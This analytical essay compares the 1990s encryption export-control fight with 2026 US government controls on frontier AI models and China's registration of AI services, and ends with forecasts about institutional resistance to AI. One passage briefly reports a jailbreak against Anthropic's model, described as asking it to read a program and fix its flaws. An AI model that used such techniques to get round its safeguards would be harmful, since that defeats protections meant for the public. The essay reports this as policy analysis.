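Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, threatens several kinds of control that states have kept for themselves. Intelligence agencies read other countries' messages and protect their own government's. Both tasks depend on knowing more than others about codes and software flaws, and a model that finds such flaws gives that advantage to whoever uses it. States also restrict dangerous technical knowledge. US law has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret since 1946, even if a private person works one out without seeing government documents. China and some other countries limit what citizens may read about politics, and a chatbot that answered every question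 would get around those limits.

### The encryption dispute of the 1990s

The US government fought a similar battle over encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, was once far ahead of everyone else in this field. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish strong encryption methods, and personal computers later let anyone use them.

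US law classed encryption software as a weapon, so exporters needed a licence. From 1992 companies could get quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second, and it broke a 56-bit code in 56 hours. The table shows how long a machine of that speed would need to try every key.

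| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

The export limit therefore left foreign customers with encryption that the NSA could break, but others could break it too. In 1997 a student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with the university's idle computers.

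In the United States, where strong encryption was legal, the Clinton administration tried to persuade people to use a kind that the police could decrypt. Its Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, would encrypt phone calls, and two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Each call carried a block of data from which police with both halves could recover the key to that call. The receiving chip accepted the block if it passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then hold a conversation that the police could not decrypt. Few people outside the government bought phones with the chip, and the administration gave up the plan.

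Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, also challenged the export rules in court, suing in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, as speech. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no court review. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing, so Bernstein's victory set no binding precedent.

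In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over the encryption controls, let companies export mass-market products with keys of any length after a single review, except to a few countries under sanctions. People who published open-source code only had to notify the government.

US export controls on encryption failed mainly because encryption was easy to copy and other countries could make it. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. The rules allowed people to export printed books, so volunteers later shipped PGP's source code on paper and scanned it in Europe. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. American software companies were losing sales to these products, and online shops needed strong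 encryption to protect credit cards, so businesses lobbied against the controls alongside civil liberties groups.

The security argument against encryption was that it would let criminals and terrorists escape surveillance. This took a long time to affect the police. The federal courts' yearly wiretap reports recorded no case between 2001 and 2011 in which encryption kept officers from reading what they had intercepted. Encrypted phones later caused more trouble, though in 2018 the FBI admitted that it had greatly overstated how many it could not open. These figures don't cover foreign intelligence, where the NSA's losses are secret and may have been larger.

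The controls also did lasting harm to the public they were supposed to protect. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites fall back on the short export-grade keys, because servers still accepted them 15 years after the rules changed.

A frontier model is easier to control than PGP, which fitted on a floppy disk. Most leading US models run on servers their developers control, so a government can have a model switched off everywhere with one order. Developers lose this control once they publish a model's weights, the trained parameters, because anyone can then download and run them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and many American firms already use these models.

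### A voluntary framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an advanced ability to attack computer systems. President Trump had opposed regulating AI, but on 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking ability, and it let the NSA's director decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

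Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. All this was voluntary, and one clause states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it began, after phone calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Critics objected most loudly that reviews would slow American companies in their race with China. Some also feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement.

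The order put the security agencies in charge instead of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian office that had been testing frontier models. This has a practical justification. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable testing, and VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the staff and skill to probe top models. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it has a reason to want models that are good at hacking for itself and to keep them from rivals. That interest largely matches the public's, since foreign hackers might attack Americans, but the two conflict when the NSA learns of a software flaw and has to choose between reporting it and using it.

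Just Security pointed out that the president could not have imposed licensing by executive order alone, because courts would have blocked a scheme that no statute authorized. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department turned to the export-control laws.

### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The ban applied inside the United States too, because export law can treat sharing a technology with a foreigner there as an export. To comply, the company switched off both models for everyone.

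The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), Amazon had described a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and the White House worried that China could get access to Mythos.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the jailbreak was dangerous. The company wrote that the government's letter gave no details, and that officials had described only a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. The company found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

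Anthropic was losing business and had a strong reason to play down the danger. But outsiders could test its claim about GPT-5.5 by giving that model the same code. If the claim is right, withdrawing Fable protected nobody from that technique while GPT-5.5 remained on sale. The government may have known of something worse, but it has not published any evidence.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reports that the company had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against hacking and to cooperate more with the government. The safeguards address a security concern, but the scope of the cooperation matters more for judging the government's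 motives. Lutnick himself said that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI released the model on 26 June to about 20 government-approved organisations. The administration wanted intelligence agencies to find possible threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

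OpenAI complied, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with the company. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the public launch would follow on 9 July, a delay of 13 days.

OpenAI's later conduct suggests that the security concern was more than a pretext. In September it rated the hacking ability of its next model, Astra, as "critical" and limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Although a frightening rating can also work as advertising, keeping features from paying customers costs money.

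### Licensing in practice

In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner makes the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Export controls had shown what the government could do to a company, and OpenAI accepted the request about GPT-5.6 two weeks later. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it. In practice, developers therefore need the government's consent under rules the public can't read.

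Conner works for a think tank close to the Democrats, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group on the right, had already described the order as involuntary preapproval. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without saying so publicly. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it.

The more serious accusation is that the government might use this power to reward friends and punish enemies. Conner notes that the Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic since February and has tried to have it designated a supply-chain risk. He also imagines an administration that gives its own party access to a powerful model before the other party. He concedes, however, that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

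OpenAI also had to wait for approval, even though it had signed a contract with the Defense Department, which is some evidence that the government wasn't simply pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. However, OpenAI received a request in advance and kept selling its older models, while Anthropic had to shut down a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. Without the framework or the test results, outsiders can't tell whether the two models posed different risks. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that approval depended on an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

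Many critics of the secrecy want the government to have more power over releases, as long as a law defines it. Third Way favours mandatory tests because a company can withdraw from voluntary ones. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order created a workable system but should have made it compulsory. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute. Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

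*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that a licensing law for model weights should include protections for speech even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. If models must pass a security test to be licensed, the government has a fair reason to keep the questions secret, because developers could otherwise train models to pass them and hackers might learn from them. It has less reason to hide the pass mark, the deadline or the way to appeal. A government concerned only with security could publish all three and clear any model that passed. A clear standard, a deadline and a way to appeal are much the same safeguards that the judges in Bernstein's case found missing from the licensing rules for encryption software.

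The system's effect on American competitiveness is also in dispute. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Delays of two or three weeks are unlikely to do this by themselves. Foreign customers may care more that Fable became unavailable in one evening, which gives them a reason to prefer a model that no US official can switch off.

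### The request to pause cryptography research

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a fast method for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the result, or proved that none exists. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might find such a method.

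AI companies have published some work of this kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos, one on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomed the timing because engineers were already replacing older methods with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and AI could test the new methods during the transition.

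On 30 November Anthropic published further results, on the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods, but it and OpenAI withheld other findings. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei reports that the administration did ask for a pause but that it is unclear whether every company agreed. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

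Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the theory of cryptography, responded the day after the *Times* report with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports giving defenders time to repair a weakness before anyone publishes it. But she opposes slowing the research, because people come to trust codes that survive attacks and nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few companies. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

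On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies would not publish their methods. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years early. They also cited Goldwasser's argument against slowing research.

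Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser's position because a third laboratory, perhaps in China, could do the same. In that case, a pause in the United States would delay the defenders' warning more than the attack. The best argument for a pause is that China could steal the work, a fear among officials that VandeHei also reports. A thief would get a finished method without needing the talent or computing power to discover it.

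The NSA's public advice counts against the suspicion that it wanted the weaknesses for its own spying. On 2 December it urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which would protect new messages from the NSA as well. But the move can't protect messages already intercepted and stored, so a team that reported to the NSA could still help it read years of old traffic. The agency has protected communications while preserving its ability to spy before. In the 1970s it helped strengthen a national encryption standard against an attack that outside researchers first published around 1990, but it also pressed for a shorter key, which a rich government could hope to break.

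Secrecy makes it hard to judge the danger of the encryption flaws that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two government notices of 2 December. In one, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both notices can be right if an attack is possible but still expensive. Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that outsiders can easily check a complete attack by running the code, while a partial speed-up may need experts to examine the proof. Neither check is possible when the companies withhold the method.

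OpenAI and Anthropic are also making their models refuse to help develop attacks on widely used cryptography. This could stop a criminal, but it makes the companies gatekeepers for university cryptographers, who test codes by trying to break them.

### China's registration of AI services

China requires approval before the public can use an AI service, and the government examines the model's output as well as its capabilities. The rules, in force since August 2023, apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Providers must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, which had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

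A 2024 technical standard set out the tests, and a national standard with similar requirements replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the state or damage its image. The others include discrimination, violations of privacy and copyright, and inaccurate answers. The company runs the tests itself or hires someone to run them, then submits the results.

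| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes that the chatbot must answer acceptably, so a company cannot pass by making it avoid politics altogether. Officials then question the model themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that many of their questions were about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping, and that companies that failed could spend months guessing what to change.

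In China, the provider of an approved AI service must police it. The provider must stop illegal output, retrain the model to prevent a repeat and report the incident to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must restrict or close the account, keep the records and report the user. The English Crown similarly relied on the Stationers' Company to police printing, and gave it a monopoly in return. Chinese developers get no monopoly, but registration and the national internet filter protect them from competition from foreign chatbots such as ChatGPT.

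China's government says the system protects the public, and parts of it do. Tests for discrimination, privacy and accuracy would make sense in any country. Other parts mainly protect the Communist Party. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, users found that it would not discuss the 1989 killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square, although an accurate answer would endanger only the government.

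The scope of the rules is further evidence, since they exempt models that a company or laboratory uses without offering them to the public, even though a model that could help make a weapon is also dangerous when used privately. Under the 2024 standard, providers should watch for the use of AI in making malware and biological or chemical weapons, but the standard sets no pass mark for either. The priorities in the US order are almost the opposite, since its classified test covers hacking and nothing in its text concerns political opinions.

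The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that the American system could come to resemble China's. A company that can't earn anything from a model until officials approve it has a strong reason to agree to whatever they ask, and their requests could move from security to speech. No public evidence shows that US officials have made requests about speech. But Chinese companies at least know which categories the state will test them on, while an American company could privately agree to change its model's answers and might never have to tell its users.

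## What the cases share, where they differ and what they predict

Anthropic's model Fable was offline for 19 days, while the English Crown licensed printing for most of 138 years. The table compares the nine cases and gives the telegraph two rows because the disputes in France and Chicago had little in common. "Delay" is how long resistance kept the public from using the technology at all, so a long fight can cause no delay. The table omits the Ottoman sultans because historians disagree about whether they resisted printing.

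| Gatekeeper (technology) | Stood to lose | Main means of resistance | Chokepoint | Delay | Outcome | Protective function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic Church, English Crown (printing) | Authority over belief and politics | Censorship, licensing, co-option of the printers' guild | Printers' premises | None for the press, decades for some books | Presses spread, and the controls later faded or lapsed | Copyright kept the protection against piracy |
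| French state (telegraph) | Sole use of fast news | Prohibition, then supervision | Towers and wires | 14 years from the ban to a public service | State monopoly that also carried private messages | Doubtful, since the rebels of 1848 needed no telegraph |
| Chicago Board of Trade (ticker) | Customers | Contracts and lawsuits | Price data | None, as bucket shops lasted over 30 years | Bucket shops almost gone by 1915 | Rigged bets ended, risky borrowing did not |
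| US banks (money market funds) | Cheap deposits | Lobbying for reserve requirements | None within their reach | None | Congress let banks copy the funds | No insurance until the government stepped in, in 2008 |
| Taxi owners, later ride-hailing drivers (Uber, robotaxis) | Licence values, later wages | Licensing, limits on numbers, demands for a human on board | Permission to operate | Little for Uber in most of the US; robotaxis still waiting in several places | Uber won; robotaxis undecided | Insurance and some driver checks returned after harm |
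| US lawyers (legal software, chatbots) | Fees | Lawsuits and licensing law | The software's publisher | Months in Texas | Software legal with a disclaimer; chatbots undecided | Nothing yet like a complaint to the bar |
| US doctors (diagnosis, prescriptions) | Fees for reports and visits | Review requirements | Regulators' approval | Continuing | Assistants accepted; autonomy in a few tasks | Mostly still with doctors |
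| Churches and muftis (religious chatbots) | Authority over guidance | Advice and rulings for believers | None | None | Chatbots spread; sacraments stay with priests | Nobody checks most answers |
| Amazon, publishers (AI agents, AI answers) | Advertising income | Blocking, lawsuits, paid deals | Accounts and web pages | Months so far | Undecided | Fraud checks could survive; money for reporting is at risk |
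| US and Chinese governments (frontier AI) | Control of hacking tools and, in China, of political speech | Licensing, export controls, co-option | Developers' servers | Days or weeks in the US, sometimes months in China | Release needs official consent in practice | Hard to judge in the US, where the tests are secret |

### Patterns and exceptions

Gatekeepers have usually restricted a technology without keeping it out for good. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that in England even burning people at the stake could not keep up with the volume of print, so the Crown turned to licensing. Gatekeepers can achieve a limited aim, but they lose something in doing so. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2022) conclude that Catholic censorship suppressed dissent but that the Church also lost creative minds because of it.

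The bucket shops fit this pattern worst, because the Board of Trade and its allies wiped them out. The shops depended on prices that only the Board's members could produce, and ordinary brokers were able to take many of their customers. Few other bypasses have had both weaknesses.

Incumbents who can use a new technology tend to adopt it and then argue about who else may have it. Banks, lawyers, Amazon and Ottoman scholars all did this. In the Ottoman case, Başaran cites a 1789 decree in which Sultan Abdülhamid I declared that printing depended on learned people to correct the books. Taxi owners are the exception. They could have built an app, but it would not have restored the value of a medallion once any driver could compete.

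Newcomers have done well when the public was using their product before legislators acted, as with money market funds and Uber, but badly when they needed a new law first, as robotaxi companies did in Massachusetts and Washington, D.C. Illinois is a partial exception. It banned AI therapy after people had begun confiding in chatbots, but general chatbots remain in use there.

When bypassing a gatekeeper removes a safeguard, the safeguard is usually rebuilt only after visible harm. California required insurance for Uber drivers waiting for a ride request only after one had killed a child, and money market funds had no guarantee until the run of 2008. Copyright fits this pattern least well, because the Stationers lobbied for their old protection without waiting for a disaster and got part of it back within 15 years.

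### What legislators say about AI and work

Many of these restrictions depend on legislatures. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words about AI and automation, then used a language model to find the 5,317 speeches that linked AI to work and to label what each speaker proposed. The model's decisions about relevance matched the main human coder's 97.8 percent of the time, but its labels for proposals were less reliable.

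| Response | Share of all responses | Largest topic within it |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling and investing in AI | 55.2% | Growth and national investment (39.1%) |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% | Copyright, creative work and media (36.1%) |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining employees (45.6%) |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support (64.0%) |

Even the 21.8 percent overstates the wish to restrict AI, because nearly a quarter of those responses concerned regulation designed to be compatible with innovation. Without them, restriction accounts for about a sixth of all responses. Copyright alone accounts for roughly 8 percent, more than three times as much as compensation, which suggests that publishers and artists have been better at getting politicians' attention than most other workers.

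The parties disagree most about whether AI is a threat. In speeches with a clear view, radical-left parties called AI a threat to work about 90 percent of the time, while conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties called it an opportunity 80 to 86 percent of the time. Governing parties were also somewhat more favourable than opposition parties. An incumbent institution that wants a national restriction will therefore find most of its allies out of power.

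Workers who expect no compensation have more reason to fight the technology itself. Acemoglu and Robinson argued that those who stand to lose from a technology block it partly because nobody can promise to pay them afterwards. Parliaments are barely discussing compensation, and in New York, indebted taxi drivers got relief only after a hunger strike.

Chueri and Törnberg acknowledge that speeches are a weak guide to laws. Only about one speech in 285 was about AI and work, although the share of AI speeches that mentioned work rose from 18 to 33.8 percent over the period. The sample also leaves out committees, regulators and state legislatures, where American lawyers, doctors and drivers have done most of their lobbying. A profession can get a review requirement from a state without any national parliament debating it.

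### Forecasts

Partial restrictions were the usual outcome in the historical cases, and the AI cases have mostly followed that pattern so far. Each confidence level below is a judgement of how likely the forecast is if its condition holds.

| Who resists | Condition | Forecast | By the end of | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | No AI disaster kills thousands of people | No G7 country bans general chatbots nationwide for a year or more | 2029 | 90% | One such ban |
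| States | Chinese companies keep publishing model weights | Open-weight models match any ability the US restricts within 18 months | 2029 | 70% | A restricted ability that none has matched after 18 months |
| Doctors | Most US doctors still earn fees for each service | At least 40 US states require a clinician to approve any new treatment AI prescribes | 2029 | 85% | Eleven states that let AI start treatment alone |
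| Lawyers | Chatbots do not pose as lawyers | No US state keeps general chatbots from giving legal advice for two years | 2030 | 80% | A ban that the main developers obey for two years |
| Drivers | Waymo's crash rate stays well below the human rate | Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in at least two of Illinois, Massachusetts and Washington, D.C. | 2031 | 75% | Two of the three still without them |
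| Catholic Church | The Church keeps its present doctrine of the sacraments | It neither accepts absolution by AI nor forbids Catholics to ask AI about doctrine | 2035 | 95% | Either step |
| Islamic authorities | Many Malaysians ask chatbots instead of muftis | At least one Malaysian state requires approval for religious chatbots | 2030 | 55% | No such rule |
| Online shops | Amazon can still block agents by technical means | Amazon lets another company's agent into customers' accounts under a contract | 2028 | 80% | No such contract |
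| Publishers | The US government keeps supporting AI companies in court | Publishers win no general right to payment for AI training on lawfully acquired works | 2029 | 75% | Such a right from Congress or the Supreme Court |

The nearest precedent for states is encryption, where hundreds of foreign products undid the American controls. The forecast for open-weight models is less certain because training a frontier model costs far more than writing an encryption program. A Chinese company might also stop publishing weights, or its government might force it to stop.

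Opponents who cannot ban a chatbot can still try to block construction of the data centres it runs in. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill in March 2026 for a federal moratorium on new data centres. That June, New York State moved closer to a similar pause, according to Michigan Public's *Get with the times* (2026). A pause in one state would probably move construction to another, much as the Paris indexes moved printing to Lyon, and New Yorkers could still use the same chatbots. A federal moratorium would be harder to escape and could slow the next generation of models.

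Professions have had mixed success in resisting AI. New York's legislators narrowed their chatbot bill and Utah's doctors could not stop the trial of AI prescription renewals, but Illinois banned AI therapy. Doctors in Danish hospitals earn salaries, so if fees drive doctors' resistance, Danish hospitals should let AI report normal chest X-rays on its own before American hospitals do, provided the software is equally accurate in both countries. This has perhaps a 60 percent chance of happening by the end of 2030, and an American hospital doing it first would count against the theory.

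The Catholic forecast runs for nine years because the Church changes its rules slowly and has little reason to hurry. In Malaysia, by contrast, some states already license religious teachers. Extending that licensing to chatbots would be easy to legislate but hard to enforce against a foreign company, so the forecast probability is only slightly above even.

Amazon gains more from charging a fee than from turning its own customers away. Publishers have a harder task because they need the courts. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counted 142 US copyright cases against AI companies by September. Butterick, who represents plaintiffs in eight of them, also reported that the US government had filed a statement supporting the view that AI training is fair use. Judges need not follow that statement, but in most past cases where gatekeepers won, the state supported them or was at least neutral.

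### Whether professionals can resist better than craftsmen

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* predicts that lawyers and doctors will have little more success resisting AI than the Luddites had resisting textile machinery. Textiles employed as many as a million people in Britain at the time, but there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them. Most people stood to gain cheaper cloth. The article predicts that cheaper legal help will likewise outweigh lawyers' complaints.

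Yet the article concedes that professionals are a much larger share of the population than skilled weavers were and have far more influence over politics and the media. In a reply that Transformer published below the article, one reader makes this difference the main objection. The reader argues that lawyers, academics and doctors shape the policies that determine how fast AI spreads, and doubts that new industries will absorb the people it displaces, since AI could do the new jobs too.

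In *Managing the AI Backlash* (2023), the economist Campanella compared the professions with medieval guilds. Guilds accepted tools that helped their members and fought tools that replaced them. In fifteenth-century Cologne, for example, the linen-twisters banned horse-powered wheels. Campanella predicted that doctors would insist on making the final decision in AI-assisted diagnosis, and they have. He also expected law firm partners to welcome AI that did their junior colleagues' work, so the members of a profession may not all resist.

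But his best-known example is wrong. He writes that scribes' guilds kept printing from wide use until the eighteenth century, but Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing* reports that almost 150 presses had published more than 4,000 editions in Venice alone by 1500. He also expected stronger resistance in Europe because the United States had no craft guilds, but American state bars and medical boards have resisted hard without that history.

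Licensed professions limit entry, so they have rents to spend on lobbying as well as access to legislators. Comin and Hobijn's model would predict this advantage, because in it old producers who compete freely with each other earn too little to pay for political barriers. Money and access make review requirements and slow approvals likely, but they give professions less power over a client who asks a chatbot at home.

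Transformer adds that the more labour a technology saves, the more likely it is to meet serious barriers. This seems to conflict with Comin and Hobijn's finding that lobbying matters least when the new technology is far better than the old. Both can be true, since a large gain provokes more opposition but also gives users more reason to get round the barriers.

### Whether institutions set the pace

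Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly but argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it affects society. Even if AI finds new drugs faster, for instance, patients will still have to wait for clinical trials. They want researchers to ask how to speed up trials, rather than treat them as fixed or assume that a superintelligence would sweep them aside. They also criticise efforts to preserve the status quo for its own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice.

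The self-driving car example is fair for Waymo, given its crash record. The legal example is weaker because New York's legislators dropped the broad ban they had proposed.

Two of the three had made a similar argument in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI with electricity and the internet. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

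Neely (2026), a consultant who largely agrees with them, has a different worry. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, he notes that organisations which change their procedures quickly can break controls they later wish they had kept. He still prefers deliberate change to waiting, because staff will use the tools anyway. Managers then have to work out which approvals prevent harm and which are only habit. Outsiders face the same problem with a gatekeeper's rules.

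The cases support Kapoor and colleagues' argument where AI needs permission to act, as in Utah's trial of prescription renewals. But institutions have much less control when a person only wants an answer. Practising Christians did not need their churches to change before they could ask AI for spiritual guidance, and many were already doing so when Barna found that few pastors felt ready to advise them about it.

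### A biased sample

In the 1470s Filippo de Strata, a friar and copyist in Venice, asked the doge to ban printing. Writers still quote him, partly because his plea failed so completely. He had a point about quality. Engelsberg Ideas describes a very inaccurate edition of Ovid that crowded out a better one printed a few months later. When incumbents stop a technology before the public has tried it, they leave fewer such stories. The famous fights therefore make resistance look more common and less effective than it is.

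Comin and Hobijn's 20 technologies are a better sample, but all of them spread widely enough for someone to record their use. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looks for the opposite cases, technologies that people had strong reasons to use but held back from. Its examples are nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* describes nuclear power as one of several long pauses that existing institutions have achieved. It argues that rules can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop other countries from copying existing technology.

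People can already download some of today's chatbots, so a lasting ban would be hard to enforce. The next frontier model is more like a nuclear power station, because only a few companies can build one, and doing so takes a large site and a lot of electricity. The forecast that G7 countries won't ban chatbots is therefore weak evidence about whether they will pause the training of more powerful models.

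Two of the best-known stories about printing are also doubtful: that the Paris scribes delayed the press for 20 years, and that the sultans banned it for more than two centuries. Accepting them would exaggerate resistance and make lasting prohibition look more common than it does in the table. Schwartz argues that the story of the Ottoman ban grew out of European scholars' search for a reason why the Ottomans did not print, and that many historians still assume print would have transformed Ottoman society. People who expect AI to transform medicine could make the same mistake by blaming doctors for slow adoption when patients do not want the product or it does not work well enough.

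### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

Gatekeepers once had decades to organise. McCune (2008), in *Technology Adoption*, reports an estimate, based on 15 technologies in 166 countries, that the average country adopted a new technology 47 years after its invention. Another study by Comin and Hobijn found that technologies have spread much faster since the Second World War. Perplexity's shopping browser faced a lawsuit about four months after its launch. Such speed leaves legislatures little time to respond and favours those who can act within a day, such as a shop that blocks an agent or a government that orders a model offline. It also makes the forecasts less reliable on timing than on direction.

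Money market funds and Uber each threatened one industry, while a single chatbot can draft a court motion, explain a verse of the Quran and suggest a diagnosis. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* describes AI as able to perform far more tasks than any earlier technology. Several professions could unite against the same product, as Campanella expected, and the first version of New York's bill covered many of them. But a developer can also give up one profession's work and keep most of its customers, which Uber could not have done. OpenAI might restrict legal answers after a few expensive lawsuits, even if no state banned them. That possibility is the main reason not to be more confident in the forecast about legal chatbots.

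Professionals can use the same AI models as their clients. This makes a requirement for licensed review especially attractive to them, because they can let AI do much of the work and still collect the fee. Scribes could not keep their trade while leaving the copying to the press.

AI companies are becoming gatekeepers themselves. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues warned that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate power and decisions in "an engineering elite". OpenAI already chooses which testers may use its models' strongest hacking abilities. If AI assistants replace Amazon's search page, their developers will decide which sellers a customer sees, and could charge sellers for a good position, as Amazon does.

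Competition limits this power for now. A customer who distrusts one chatbot can switch to another within minutes, but nobody in Germany can buy a flat without a notary. Licensing could weaken that competition, because a small developer would have to pass much the same tests as a large one. A $50 million licence, for example, would cost a company with 500 million users 10 cents per user, and a company with one million users $50 per user.

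A government that relied on a few licensed companies to watch for dangerous uses would also have a reason to keep them in business, as the Crown had with the Stationers. If Congress requires licences for frontier models before 2030, there is about a 60 percent chance that, three years after the law takes effect, only companies that were already selling such models will hold one. The prediction would be wrong if even one newcomer held a licence.

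## What the resistance means for the safety of deployed AI

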